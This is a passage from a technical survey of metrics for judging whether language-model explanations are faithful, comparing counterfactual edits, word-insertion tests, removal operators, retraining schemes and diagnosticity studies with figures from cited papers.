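| Top-k overlap | 0.01–0.45 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.53–0.76 | 0.06–0.10 |

(The figure and the text in the paper disagree about whether ChatGPT-5 or Claude was the most consistent.)

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what good agreement would look like. In the paper's example, a model classifies two camera records as not matching because one contains "D850" and the other "D750". The attribution scores are 0.8 for "D850", 0.6 for "D750" and 0.1 for "Full-frame". The counterfactual edit changes "D850" to "D750". This seems perfectly consistent with the attribution, and the top-k overlap is 1, but the attribution share is at most 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53 because changing one of the two model numbers is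 enough. An edit that rewrote both records completely would have an attribution share of 1. Attribution share therefore penalises minimal edits, while top-k overlap penalises edits that change many words.

If k was 5 for words, the value used elsewhere in the paper, changing words at random would have given an average overlap of at least 8% on records of these lengths. The self-explanations reached 5% at best. Overlap below chance would suggest that the models systematically edit words they have scored as unimportant, or that the program is matching edited words to scored ones incorrectly.

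Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Different prompts gave quite different attributions for the same answer, with average rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between 0.29 and 0.66, so an edit can't agree with all of them. The agreement measures also include edits that failed to flip the answer. On average, between 62% and 78% of word-level self-generated edits flipped it, depending on the model and prompt.

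CERTA's edits always flipped the answer because it keeps only edits that do. Its better agreement also comes partly from its design. It scores a field by how often the field was among those changed when the answer flipped, so its attributions and edits come from the same trials. ChatGPT-5 had no such trials to draw on. CERTA's word-level overlap of 10% or less is more informative, since it shows that attributions and edits can differ a lot even when both come from measurements of the same model.

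### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

The counterfactual test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, inserts a word into the input instead of hiding words already there. It can therefore be applied to free-text explanations, which don't mark specific words for a program to hide. If the inserted word changes the answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word.

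*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B. In the original text, an older man was sweeping the ground while someone entered "the building". The model assigned a probability of 99.8% to the answer that this left open whether the man was outdoors. When "the building" was changed to "the greyish building", the model assigned a probability of 93.8% to the answer that he was outdoors. Its explanation failed the test because it mentioned the sweeping but not "greyish", the word that had changed the answer.

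A model can pass this test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which measures the correlation between how far an inserted word shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it, so mentioning every word doesn't raise the score. The two tests can rank tasks in opposite orders. Llama2-70B's explanations left out 24% of the influential words on common-sense questions and 29% on an inference task, so by the original test they were more faithful on the common-sense questions. But their CCT score was 0.083 on those questions and 0.411 on the inference task. The explanations of common-sense answers mentioned most inserted words, whether or not those words had influenced the answer.

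The 2025 analysis, published at ICLR 2026, covers 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters and defines gaming precisely. A metric is gameable up to a given score if some model can reach that score even when whether its explanations mention a word is statistically independent of that word's influence. The original test is gameable up to 1, the maximum, and the CCT only up to 0. Siegel and colleagues add that Madsen's checks for attributions and redactions have a similar weakness, because a model can pass them by hiding too much. Flip rates for self-written edits also have this weakness if nothing limits the size of the edit.

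They also introduce the phi-CCT, which replaces the shift in probability with a simple yes or no for whether the answer flipped. It accounts for 92% of the variance in the CCT, so little seems to depend on having probabilities. (Parcalabescu and Frank had seen their use as an advantage of the CCT and of their own metric, CC-SHAP.) Let T be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, F the share of other words they mention, and k the number of influential words for each word that has no influence. Then

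phi-CCT = √k (T − F) / √[(Tk + F)((1 − T)k + 1 − F)]

The k is a problem, because it depends on which words the researcher inserts. Consider two invented models:

| Model | T | F | phi-CCT if k = 0.01 | phi-CCT if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Terse | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The terse model scores higher when influential words are rare, and the wordy one does when they are common, even though neither has changed how it explains itself. In practice, influential words are usually rare. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer, and both correlation metrics gave higher scores when the prompt asked for concise explanations. Siegel and colleagues propose another metric, F-AUROC, which doesn't depend on k. They prompt the model for explanations of several lengths and measure how well the mentions separate influential words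 from the rest, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Within each model family, larger models scored higher on F-AUROC.

Like comprehensiveness, these tests undervalue redundant evidence, because inserting a second sufficient reason for an answer changes little. The program also searches only for the word or another form of it, so it misses synonyms and counts an explanation as mentioning the word even if the explanation calls it irrelevant. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that frontier models resist the biases that researchers plant in such experiments, which leaves fewer flips to explain. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses the same idea to train models to name a piece of information only if their answer would have changed without it. The labels come from each model's own answers to altered inputs, so whether an explanation counts as correct again depends on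 whether the answer flips.

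## How the method of removing words changes the score

Replacing "but" with a marker lowered the film review's probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.30. Suppose that deleting the word instead, leaving "Slow, wonderful and superb", lowers the probability only to 0.75. Explanation A's comprehensiveness then falls from 0.60 to 0.15, and A fails the flip tests it passed before because the answer stays positive. The results differ only because the program used a different *removal operator*, or way of taking words out.

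Deleting "but" has about the same effect as changing it to "and", which left 0.70. This suggests that the marker itself caused most of the drop to 0.30. But deleting "wonderful" leaves the ungrammatical "Slow, but and superb", and the model's response to that could be as artificial as its response to the marker.

### Lost information or unfamiliar input

A model may lose confidence after words are removed because the words mattered or because the altered text is out-of-distribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the effect of unfamiliar inputs on an image classifier. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photo with a constant colour, the network's accuracy on a large set of photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%.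 The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, dispute that the cause of such a drop is ambiguous. If a fixed model loses confidence when a program replaces some words, the replacement caused the loss. A model trained on such inputs might have reacted differently, but it would have been a different model.

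They think the real problem is that people expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains a BERT model to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. Every score depends on the model's output when the mask is its only input, and the model learned nothing about that input from the dictionary. The output will depend largely on things like the random numbers that training started from, so two models trained on the same dictionary could give a word different scores for reasons that no user cares about. On this view, the 0.30 is a fact about the film-review model, but it doesn't explain well why an ordinary review came out positive.

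Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and measured how far accuracy fell. BERT and RoBERTa, which were both pretrained to fill in masked words, lost the least accuracy when mask tokens replaced the missing words or when the model's attention to them was switched off. Deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the best method on film sentences, and replacing words with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse. Averaging over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse.

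Hase and colleagues use accuracy to measure how unfamiliar the altered text is. That doesn't easily explain why accuracy drops with plausible replacements, since those texts should look the most familiar. The drop more likely happens because the new words add evidence of their own, as they do when an editor model fills the gaps.

### Comparing an explanation with random words

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests whether the words an explanation picks score better than the same number of random words from the same text. It removes the remaining words the same way in both cases, so any strangeness in the resulting text should affect both scores about equally. The redaction experiments with Llama2 and Tulu-2 had no such control.

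ICE starts from a quantity called normalised score retention:

NSR = [p(R alone) − p(empty input)] / [p(x) − p(empty input)]

The NSR is a rearrangement of Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and the explanation consists of "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the probability to 0.72, and an empty input gives 0.50. The NSR is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79, so the two words preserve 79% of the rise in probability from the empty input to the full one.

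A score of 0.79 is hard to judge on its own, so the program also computes the NSR of 50 random sets of words. The explanation scores higher than 46 of them, a *win rate* of 92%, compared with about 50% by chance. The denominator is the same for every set, so as long as it is positive, the win rate depends only on which set keeps the probability higher when its words are kept. ICE therefore tests sufficiency and doesn't measure whether the words were necessary. In the film review, it would rank "wonderful" above "but", as sufficiency did.

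The 92% win rate comes from deletion. ICE's other operator, *infill*, replaces the removed words with stretches of text from other examples, after filtering out words that give away a label. With infill, the same explanation's win rate is 44%, slightly worse than chance. The paper's example of replacement text is "slow, familiar", which is mildly negative despite the filter. Basu and Chakraborty accept this because they want to know whether the chosen words still dominate in realistic text. But "gorgeous" could easily be the reason for the original answer and still fail to outweigh whatever words infill inserts.

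### How much the operator matters in practice

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: short film sentences (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), inference (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). They used 500 examples per task and kept the top 20% of tokens, ranked either by attention or by gradients. These are some of the win rates:

| Model and task | Attribution | Deletion | Infill |
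|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, inference | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, inference | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, inference | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2, long reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1, long reviews | Attention | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, long reviews | Attention | 44.0% | 38.3% |

For Llama-3.2 on inference, the removal operator determines which of two explanation methods scores higher. Attention is slightly ahead of gradients under deletion and 41 points behind under infill. The gradient's win rate hardly changes, so infill can't be making all explanations look bad on this task. The words that attention picks must be useful in isolation but not among other text, though the win rates don't show why.

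With infill, attention had the higher win rate on long reviews for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves badly degraded text, while infill preserves its length.

The 44-point gap for Llama-3.2 is exceptional. Across the 21 combinations of model and short-text task, attention's win rate was higher under deletion by a median of 1.7 points and a mean of 4.6. Without Llama-3.2 on inference, the mean would be 2.7. Positive and negative gaps offset each other in the median, but even ignoring the sign, it is only 2.4. Six of the 21 gaps were 8 points or more. The method of removing words therefore usually makes little difference to these win rates but occasionally makes a very large one, and it would be hard to guess in advance which to expect.

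Other choices can change the score as much. On inference, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 63.7% with one prompt and 95.5% with another. On German text, its gradients scored higher than its attention with 10% of tokens kept (54.5% to 47.2%) but lower with half kept (42.0% to 66.6%). On French text, its attention scored 15.8% in the main results but about 49% in a separate test of rationale length, even at the same length, so some other detail of the set-up must be responsible.

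### Explanations that do worse than chance

A random baseline can also reveal explanations that are worse than random words, which Basu and Chakraborty call *anti-faithful*. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In one phrase about a "gorgeous, witty, seductive" film, the gradient method ranked "a" as the most important word and scored worse than every random set.

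But the claim that nearly a third of configurations are anti-faithful is too strong. Nine of the 18 rates it counts lie between 45% and 50%. The paper's confidence interval for a rate of 34.2% runs from 28.7% to 39.7%, and with an interval that wide, a rate of 47% is compatible with chance. Only two of the 56 configurations have rates below 40%, the threshold for anti-faithful in the paper's own colour-coded chart.

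ICE also counts ties as losses. If an explanation consists of one word from a five-word review, a random draw will match it a fifth of the time. A random explanation would therefore win only about 40% of the time, and a perfect one 80%. This hardly matters for a 20-word sentence, but ties can also arise if the model gives the same output whichever words it is given.

Basu and Chakraborty tried masks on GPT-2 with 100 short film sentences. Attention's win rate was 59.8% under deletion but about 13% with either of two mask tokens. They describe the masked outputs as degenerate and don't use masks on the larger models. The outputs may have been nearly identical whichever words were masked, in which case most comparisons would be ties and the low win rate wouldn't measure attention's faithfulness. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in ordinary text, so there is no reason to expect it to handle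 masks as well as BERT does, and the least disruptive way to remove words for one type of model can be useless for another.

### Whether agreement between operators is a sign of faithfulness

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. They support this with six cases where they consider the right verdict known. Four are short phrases for which Llama-3.1's gradients picked "a" or "uses" instead of words like "funny" or "heartfelt", and the win rate was 0% under both operators. The other two are whole configurations. Llama-3.1's gradients on inference had win rates of 97.2% and 90.1% under the two operators, and Qwen's attention on long reviews had win rates of 94.9% and 96.3%.

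None of these verdicts is known to be correct. The four phrases count as failures because "a" is an implausible reason to call a film good. But the same paper found almost no correlation between win rates and overlap with the words humans had marked (below 0.04 in absolute value for each of three models), so plausibility is a poor guide to the right verdict. The two successes seem to count as faithful because their win rates are high, which makes the argument circular.

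The two rates are also often close, falling within 6 points of each other in 15 of the 21 short-text cases. For LFM2 on film sentences, for example, they are 45.4% and 45.5%, and attention is no better than chance under either operator. Because both operators keep the same words and discard the rest, they both miss what sufficiency misses, such as the role of "but" in the film review. Agreement is good evidence that a score isn't an artifact of one operator, but a much weaker reason to believe the explanation.

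### Retraining the model on redacted data

Hooker and colleagues' procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important in every training and test image. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, so that the test inputs are no longer unfamiliar. The explanation method is good if the new network does worse than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels replaced.

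"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first compares removal with and without retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when the uninformative features were removed first, so the worst possible ranking looked reasonable. With ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, accuracy held up until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

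ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues built 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. They also acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the explanations. ROAR can test whether gradients tend to find informative pixels in a dataset, but not which of two explanations is right about a single review.

Redundancy causes problems here too. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the model relies on "great", a faithful explanation may ignore "liked", but a model retrained without "great" will use "liked" instead. Their Recursive ROAR therefore recalculates importance after each round of masking and retraining, so "liked" can rank highest once "great" is masked. On one set of long medical texts, gradients beat the random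 baseline only in this version. No explanation method was consistently the best across eight datasets and two types of model. After the first round, however, the test depends on new explanations rather than the original one.

Retraining also measures how much the removed features reveal about the correct label, whether or not the original model used them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with a small example. Each input has two random bits, and the label is a copy of the first. One explainer highlights whichever bit the model relies on, which is sometimes the second. Another ignores the model and always highlights the first bit. The explainer that ignores the model gets the better ROAR score, because removing the first bit always removes the information needed to predict the label.

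Song and colleagues found a similar effect on real images. Blurring an attribution can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons with one type of blur and 74 of 81 with another. After blurring, the removed pixels form solid patches, which hides more of an object than removing scattered pixels does. They tested only images, but the two-bit example would work equally well with words.

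### Training the model to expect gaps

Another approach is to train the model on inputs with missing words from the start and then explain that model. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with most of its words removed at random and its original label kept. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. These models did much better on inputs with missing words, by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

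The scores changed substantially, sometimes by different amounts for different explanation methods. On an inference task with ordinary models, Anchors had an average sufficiency of 0.12 and LIME 0.20, where lower is better. With models trained on text with words removed, Anchors scored 0.31 and LIME 0.27, so LIME did better. On a question-answering task, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

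Hase and colleagues interpret the changes as showing how much unfamiliar inputs had distorted the original scores. Some of the fall in comprehensiveness may instead come from the training, which rewards a model for giving the original label even when most of the evidence is missing, so it learns to predict the label from whatever words remain. A film-review model trained this way would learn to answer "positive" to "Slow, [REDACTED] wonderful and superb", and explanation A would probably fail. That could be because the marker no longer distorts the model's answer, or because the model now relies less on "but".

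Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, cover the full range of gaps. While fine-tuning RoBERTa, they leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the other half, anywhere from 0% to 100%. They saw no loss of performance across 16 datasets, although training took about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial tasks. A statistical test on the model's internal activity then checks whether masked inputs look unfamiliar. With this training they almost never did, whereas they often did for ordinary models. (A test like this can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that there are none.)

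With this metric, the model tested is the one a developer would deploy, and grading an explanation requires no retraining. Explanation methods that mask words scored best, partly because the metric also masks words. Doi and colleagues' search for w* has the same advantage. One gradient method scored below random masking on short film sentences, which shows that an explanation can be worse than chance even when the model has been trained on masked text. The main limitation is that the metric needs a masked language model trained for the purpose, so it can't be used to grade explanations from a chat model that someone else has already trained.

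### Fine-tuning a copy for the test

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and leaves the original unchanged. To score an explanation, it removes a random subset of the explanation's top features from the copy's input and averages the results over many draws. It never removes a larger share of the input than was masked in training. The same copy is used for every explanation method, so this takes much less computation than ROAR. Because the training masks are random, they carry no information about any explanation. However, fine-tuning may make the copy rely on different features from the original.

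The F-Fidelity paper tested its metric by adding more and more noise to an explanation and checking whether the scores got worse as the noise increased. A perfect metric would have a correlation of −1 between noise and score. For one image dataset and explanation method, the correlation was −0.60 for F-Fidelity, 0.81 for a metric with no fine-tuning and 0.99 for ROAR. The last two metrics ranked the noisiest explanations as the best.

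On text, however, the metric without fine-tuning was already almost perfect for both sentences about films and yes/no questions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models are often robust to missing words and recommend simpler metrics in those cases. This is encouraging, but their main results come from small networks trained for one task, and telling an explanation from a noisy version of itself is much easier than choosing between A and B. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results with Gemma also suggest that general-purpose models may handle masked words less well than models fine-tuned for a task.

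### Restricting faithfulness claims to trained interventions

A team at Guide Labs made familiarity part of the definition in August 2026. According to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an attribution is faithful only with respect to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. It must meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** its scores predict what each intervention does to the output, within the tolerance.
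- **Validity:** the model's training covered the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to write by restoring masked words at every level of masking, so it learned to treat a mask as meaning roughly "no information here". The model also routes its predictions through labelled concepts. The full recipe slightly reduced performance, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. On average, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

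Under this definition, most published scores for ordinary chat models don't establish faithfulness, because nobody trained those models to treat a gap as missing information. The definition seems too strict in some cases, since chat models have presumably read many documents containing "[REDACTED]", and deleting a word often leaves an ordinary sentence, such as "Slow, wonderful and superb". The definition also lacks a threshold for how often an altered input must occur in training to count as covered.

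Validity also doesn't determine which of several trained interventions to use. Training a model on every pattern of masks includes the review with only "wonderful" masked and the review with every word except "wonderful" masked. Both interventions are therefore valid under the definition, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency could still disagree about explanation B.

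## Testing the metrics themselves

Comprehensiveness favours explanation A of the film review and sufficiency favours B, so it would help to know which metric is more often right. Researchers can't check this on ordinary explanations, because they don't know which ones are more faithful. But they can build pairs of explanations in which one is very likely more faithful, and count how often a metric gives that one the better score.

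### Real attributions against random ones

Chan and colleagues call this success rate *diagnosticity*. If u and v are two explanations of the same output, then

diagnosticity = P(the metric scores u better than v, given that u is more faithful than v)

They used an attribution from a real method as u, and made v by giving each word a random score between 0 and 1. The random scores don't depend on the model, so the real attribution should nearly always be more faithful.

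There will be exceptions, since a random ranking can put the right word first by luck. Let ε be the share of pairs that are the wrong way round, D the true diagnosticity, and q the rate at which the metric scores u better even in the wrong pairs. Then

measured rate = (1 − ε)D + εq = D + ε(q − D)

Both q and D lie between 0 and 1, so the measured rate differs from D by at most ε. If 5% of the pairs are the wrong way round, a measured rate of 75% means the true rate is between 70% and 80%.

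Chan and colleagues assume that ε is small but don't estimate it. Four of their six attribution variants use gradients, and other studies have found that gradient methods do no better than random words on some models. If that were true here, about a third of the pairs would be in the wrong order, and the bound would be too loose to separate any of the better metrics.

The tests covered six metrics on three datasets (film sentences, long film reviews and news topics) and two models (BERT and a small convolutional network). Each combination of dataset and model had 8,000 pairs. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

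| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| MONO | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Flip fraction | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| CORR | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Top-word flip | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

With 8,000 pairs, sampling error is about one point either way on a single dataset. Comprehensiveness has the best average for both models, but on the convolutional network it is less than a point ahead of sufficiency and MONO. Comprehensiveness and MONO each came first in three of the six combinations. The main reason to prefer comprehensiveness and sufficiency over MONO is therefore that they take less computation.

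### What happens to ties

The top-word flip metric scores 8.1%, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss, because it usually gives both explanations a 0 and Chan and colleagues count these ties as failures. The other 91.9% of comparisons are therefore mostly ties, rather than cases where the random explanation scored higher.

If a tie counted as half a success, the score would be

50% + (wins − losses) / 2

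The non-random explanation wins 8.1% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often it loses, but even if it never did, the score would be only 54%. That is still poor, but the reason is that the metric rarely gives the two explanations different scores. When the scores do differ, the metric may well be right. If the random explanation won 1% of the time, for example, the metric would be right in 89% of those cases.

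The rule on ties may also have lowered the flip fraction's score, since both explanations get a 1 if removing words never flips the answer. If all its failures on BERT were ties, giving ties half credit would raise its score from 67.6% to 83.8%, well above comprehensiveness. That assumption is surely too generous, but the nine-point gap between these metrics is hard to interpret without knowing how many ties there were. Half credit would raise comprehensiveness less because two probabilities are seldom exactly equal.

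### Attributions made by removing words

The two attribution variants that don't use gradients, LIME and word omission, both work by removing words. Comprehensiveness also removes words, so in about a third of the pairs it is applied to attributions produced in much the same way. It will tend to give these higher values than random scores even if removing words is a bad way to find out what a model relied on.

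In the film review, hiding "but" has the largest effect of any single word in the table, perhaps only because the model reacts oddly to the marker. Word omission using that marker would rank "but" first, and comprehensiveness using the same marker would give that ranking a high score. The test would then count this as a success for comprehensiveness. Comparing against random scores can't expose the mistake, because random scores are unlikely to contain the same error.

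Chan and colleagues don't break down their results by attribution method. If comprehensiveness favoured the removal-based attributions 95% of the time, a rate of only about 68% on the gradient-based ones would give its average of 76.7%. Every metric in the table removes words, so all may benefit, but perhaps not equally. Word omission leaves the rest of the text in place, and so does comprehensiveness when it removes a few top words, but sufficiency discards nearly everything. This might account for some of the three-point gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency on BERT.

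The test is also easier than choosing between A and B, both of which have some evidence behind them. A metric that reliably detects random numbers could still do no better than chance at that choice.

### Planting a known cause

Another approach is to control what the model relies on. In 2022, Bastings and colleagues proposed doing this for text classifiers by planting a *shortcut*, such as an artificial word, in the training data so that it predicts the label. After confirming that the trained model uses the shortcut, they check whether attribution methods rank it near the top.

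Their protocol tests attribution methods, but the same kind of model could test metrics. Suppose a model has learned to answer "positive" whenever a review contains the made-up word "zorp". For the review "Slow and dull zorp", an explanation that names "zorp" is more faithful than one that names "dull", so a sound metric should score it better. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency should both pass this test, since "zorp" is both necessary and sufficient for the answer.

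Planting two words would bring back the problems of redundancy and interaction. If either word is enough for "positive", an explanation that names only one of them scores poorly on comprehensiveness. If the model requires both, the same explanation scores poorly on sufficiency. Someone could make either metric look better by choosing which kind of shortcut to plant. A fair test would need a mixture of shortcuts similar to those real models rely on, and nobody knows what that mixture is.

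Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, used a model simple enough to have an exact explanation. They worked with tables of data instead of text. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone can calculate what each feature contributed. Starting from these correct explanations, Barr and colleagues shuffled a growing share of them, so that more and more rows of the table had an explanation belonging to another row. A good metric should get steadily worse. They tried three:

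- **Ablation** disturbs the features in order of their supposed importance and tracks how the model's performance falls.
- **PGI**, short for "prediction gap on important features", adds random noise to the top k features and measures how far the output moves. It is a close relative of comprehensiveness.
- **Bottleneck distance** leaves the input alone. It compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with the shapes that other methods produce, and favours the set most like the rest.

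Only ablation got steadily worse as the researchers shuffled more of the explanations. Bottleneck distance hardly changed until they had shuffled more than half, and PGI didn't change steadily at all. Bottleneck distance has a fairly clear problem, which Barr and colleagues acknowledge. If most of the candidates are bad, the one most like the others will probably be bad too.

PGI's failure is more worrying because PGI works much like the metrics for text. Its results depend heavily on the settings. On spam email data, three versions of one attribution method each ranked first for some choice of k. With one type of noise, random scores beat one of the real attributions.

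### Giving two copies of a model different reasons

Random scores can serve as a bad attribution when testing a metric, but metrics for free-text explanations need a different test because random text isn't an explanation. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) edits models so that two copies give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one copy receives the false fact that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no". On the first copy, an explanation that mentions research is faithful and one that mentions law isn't, so the first explanation should score higher.

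Zaman and Srivastava call the success rate *causal diagnosticity*. They count a tie as half a success, so a random metric scores 0.5. In the main experiments, they put the new facts in the prompt and used synthetic explanations that matched those facts.

Four of the metrics alter a step-by-step explanation and measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls. *Early answering* cuts the explanation short, *filler tokens* replaces it with dots, and *adding mistakes* swaps a word for its opposite. A larger fall is better for these three. *Paraphrasing* rewords the explanation, and a smaller fall is better. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. *Simulatability* measures whether the explanation helps a second model predict the answer. Each cell gives the score for Qwen2.5-7B, then for Gemma-2-9B.

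| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| CC-SHAP (step-by-step) | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
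| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Filler tokens is the best of these metrics in six of the eight cases. CC-SHAP is nearly perfect for Gemma on analogies but well below chance for Qwen on the same task. Scores also vary with model size, in no clear pattern. On analogies, filler tokens scored 0.934 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.358 with 32 billion and 0.218 with 72 billion. On counting, its scores for the same three sizes were 0.663, 0.942 and 0.903.

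A score below 0.5 could mean that the metric tends to rate unfaithful explanations above faithful ones, or that the edit failed and the supposedly faithful explanation isn't faithful. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by comparing the probabilities that each copy of the model assigned to the two explanations. On analogies, the supposedly faithful explanation had the higher probability less than half the time, which suggests that many of those pairs are mislabelled.

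Failed edits don't explain every low score. Changing Qwen's weights instead of its prompt made the analogy edits work much better, yet CC-SHAP's score fell further, to 0.246. On fact-checking, the weight edits worked far worse than the prompt edits and the filler-tokens score dropped from 0.828 to 0.498, so the pairs are the more likely cause there.

Ties matter here too. If the filler tokens metric records only whether Qwen's answer flips, its fact-checking score falls from 0.828 to 0.500. Simulatability also gives coarse scores, and its results stay within 0.012 of 0.5. If ties received half credit, the top-word flip metric would probably score close to 0.5 as well.

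A bigger concern is that Filler tokens lost its advantage when Qwen wrote the explanations itself, scoring between 0.485 and 0.528 on the four tasks. Zaman and Srivastava found that explanations for analogies and counting often didn't reflect the edited facts, in which case neither explanation in a pair is clearly better. But people want to grade the explanations that models write, and it isn't clear how far a good score on synthetic ones carries over.

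These results concern free-text explanations, so they can't settle the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The method also excludes any metric that requires a new explanation for each changed input, such as inserting a word and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two metrics can have similar diagnosticity and still disagree often. On BERT, comprehensiveness was right on 76.7% of the pairs and sufficiency on 73.6%. They would agree on only 50.3% of the pairs if they never failed on the same one, and on 96.9% if their failures overlapped as much as possible. Chan and colleagues don't report the overlap, so measuring the actual agreement requires comparing the two metrics directly.

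An agreement rate means little until one knows what chance would produce. Suppose one metric passes a share a of all explanations and another passes a share b. If their verdicts are unrelated, then

chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two metrics that each pass 90% of explanations will agree 82% of the time by chance. If one passes 25% and the other 75%, the figure is 37.5%. An agreement rate of 60% would be bad in the first case and quite good in the second. (Cohen's kappa, which Brandl and Eberle used for word overlap, makes this correction.)

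Rankings need a similar comparison. Barr and colleagues used their three metrics to rank 12 versions of real attribution methods, along with random scores, on five datasets. They conclude that the metrics show little consensus, and list each metric's top three for each dataset. The lists for bottleneck distance and ablation share four of their fifteen entries, while picking three of the 12 versions at random for each dataset would give an average of 3.75. PGI and ablation, however, have the same top three in the same order on all five datasets.

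The disagreement at the top of the rankings comes entirely from bottleneck distance, the metric we have least reason to think measures faithfulness. PGI and ablation differ in their full rankings, but that matters less to someone who only wants the best explanation. Their agreement at the top doesn't prove they are right, since PGI failed the shuffling test.

### Opposite verdicts on common-sense questions

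In August 2026, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared two metrics on free-text explanations from four models. The first comes from a framework called LExT and averages three scores:

- the share of questions about the explanation that the model judges answerable from the explanation alone, where the model also writes the questions;
- whether the model's answer changes when it reads a version of the explanation rewritten to support another answer;
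- how often the model recognises that it lacks information when a program hides the words it called important.

The score lies between 0 and 1. Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if it scored at or above the 75th percentile for that model and dataset.

The second metric adapts the counterfactual check by Madsen and colleagues, but edits the explanation instead of the input. The model changes its explanation as little as possible to support a different answer. In a new session, it answers the original question using the edited explanation. If it gives the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

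On 310 common-sense questions from the ECQA dataset, the two metrics gave opposite results for 48.3% of explanations on average. The rate ranged from 35.8% for Mistral-7B to 54.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. Across all six datasets in the study, the rate was 50.4%.

For GPT-4o-mini, the two metrics agree no more often than they would by chance. Of its 310 explanations, 95 passed only the first metric and 63 passed only the second, so the metrics agreed on the other 152, or 49.0%. The paper doesn't report how many of the 152 passed both metrics and how many failed both, but agreement is below chance whatever the split. Chance agreement is lowest for an even split, and even then it is 49.5%. For the other three models, the published counts are not enough to tell whether the metrics agree more often than chance.

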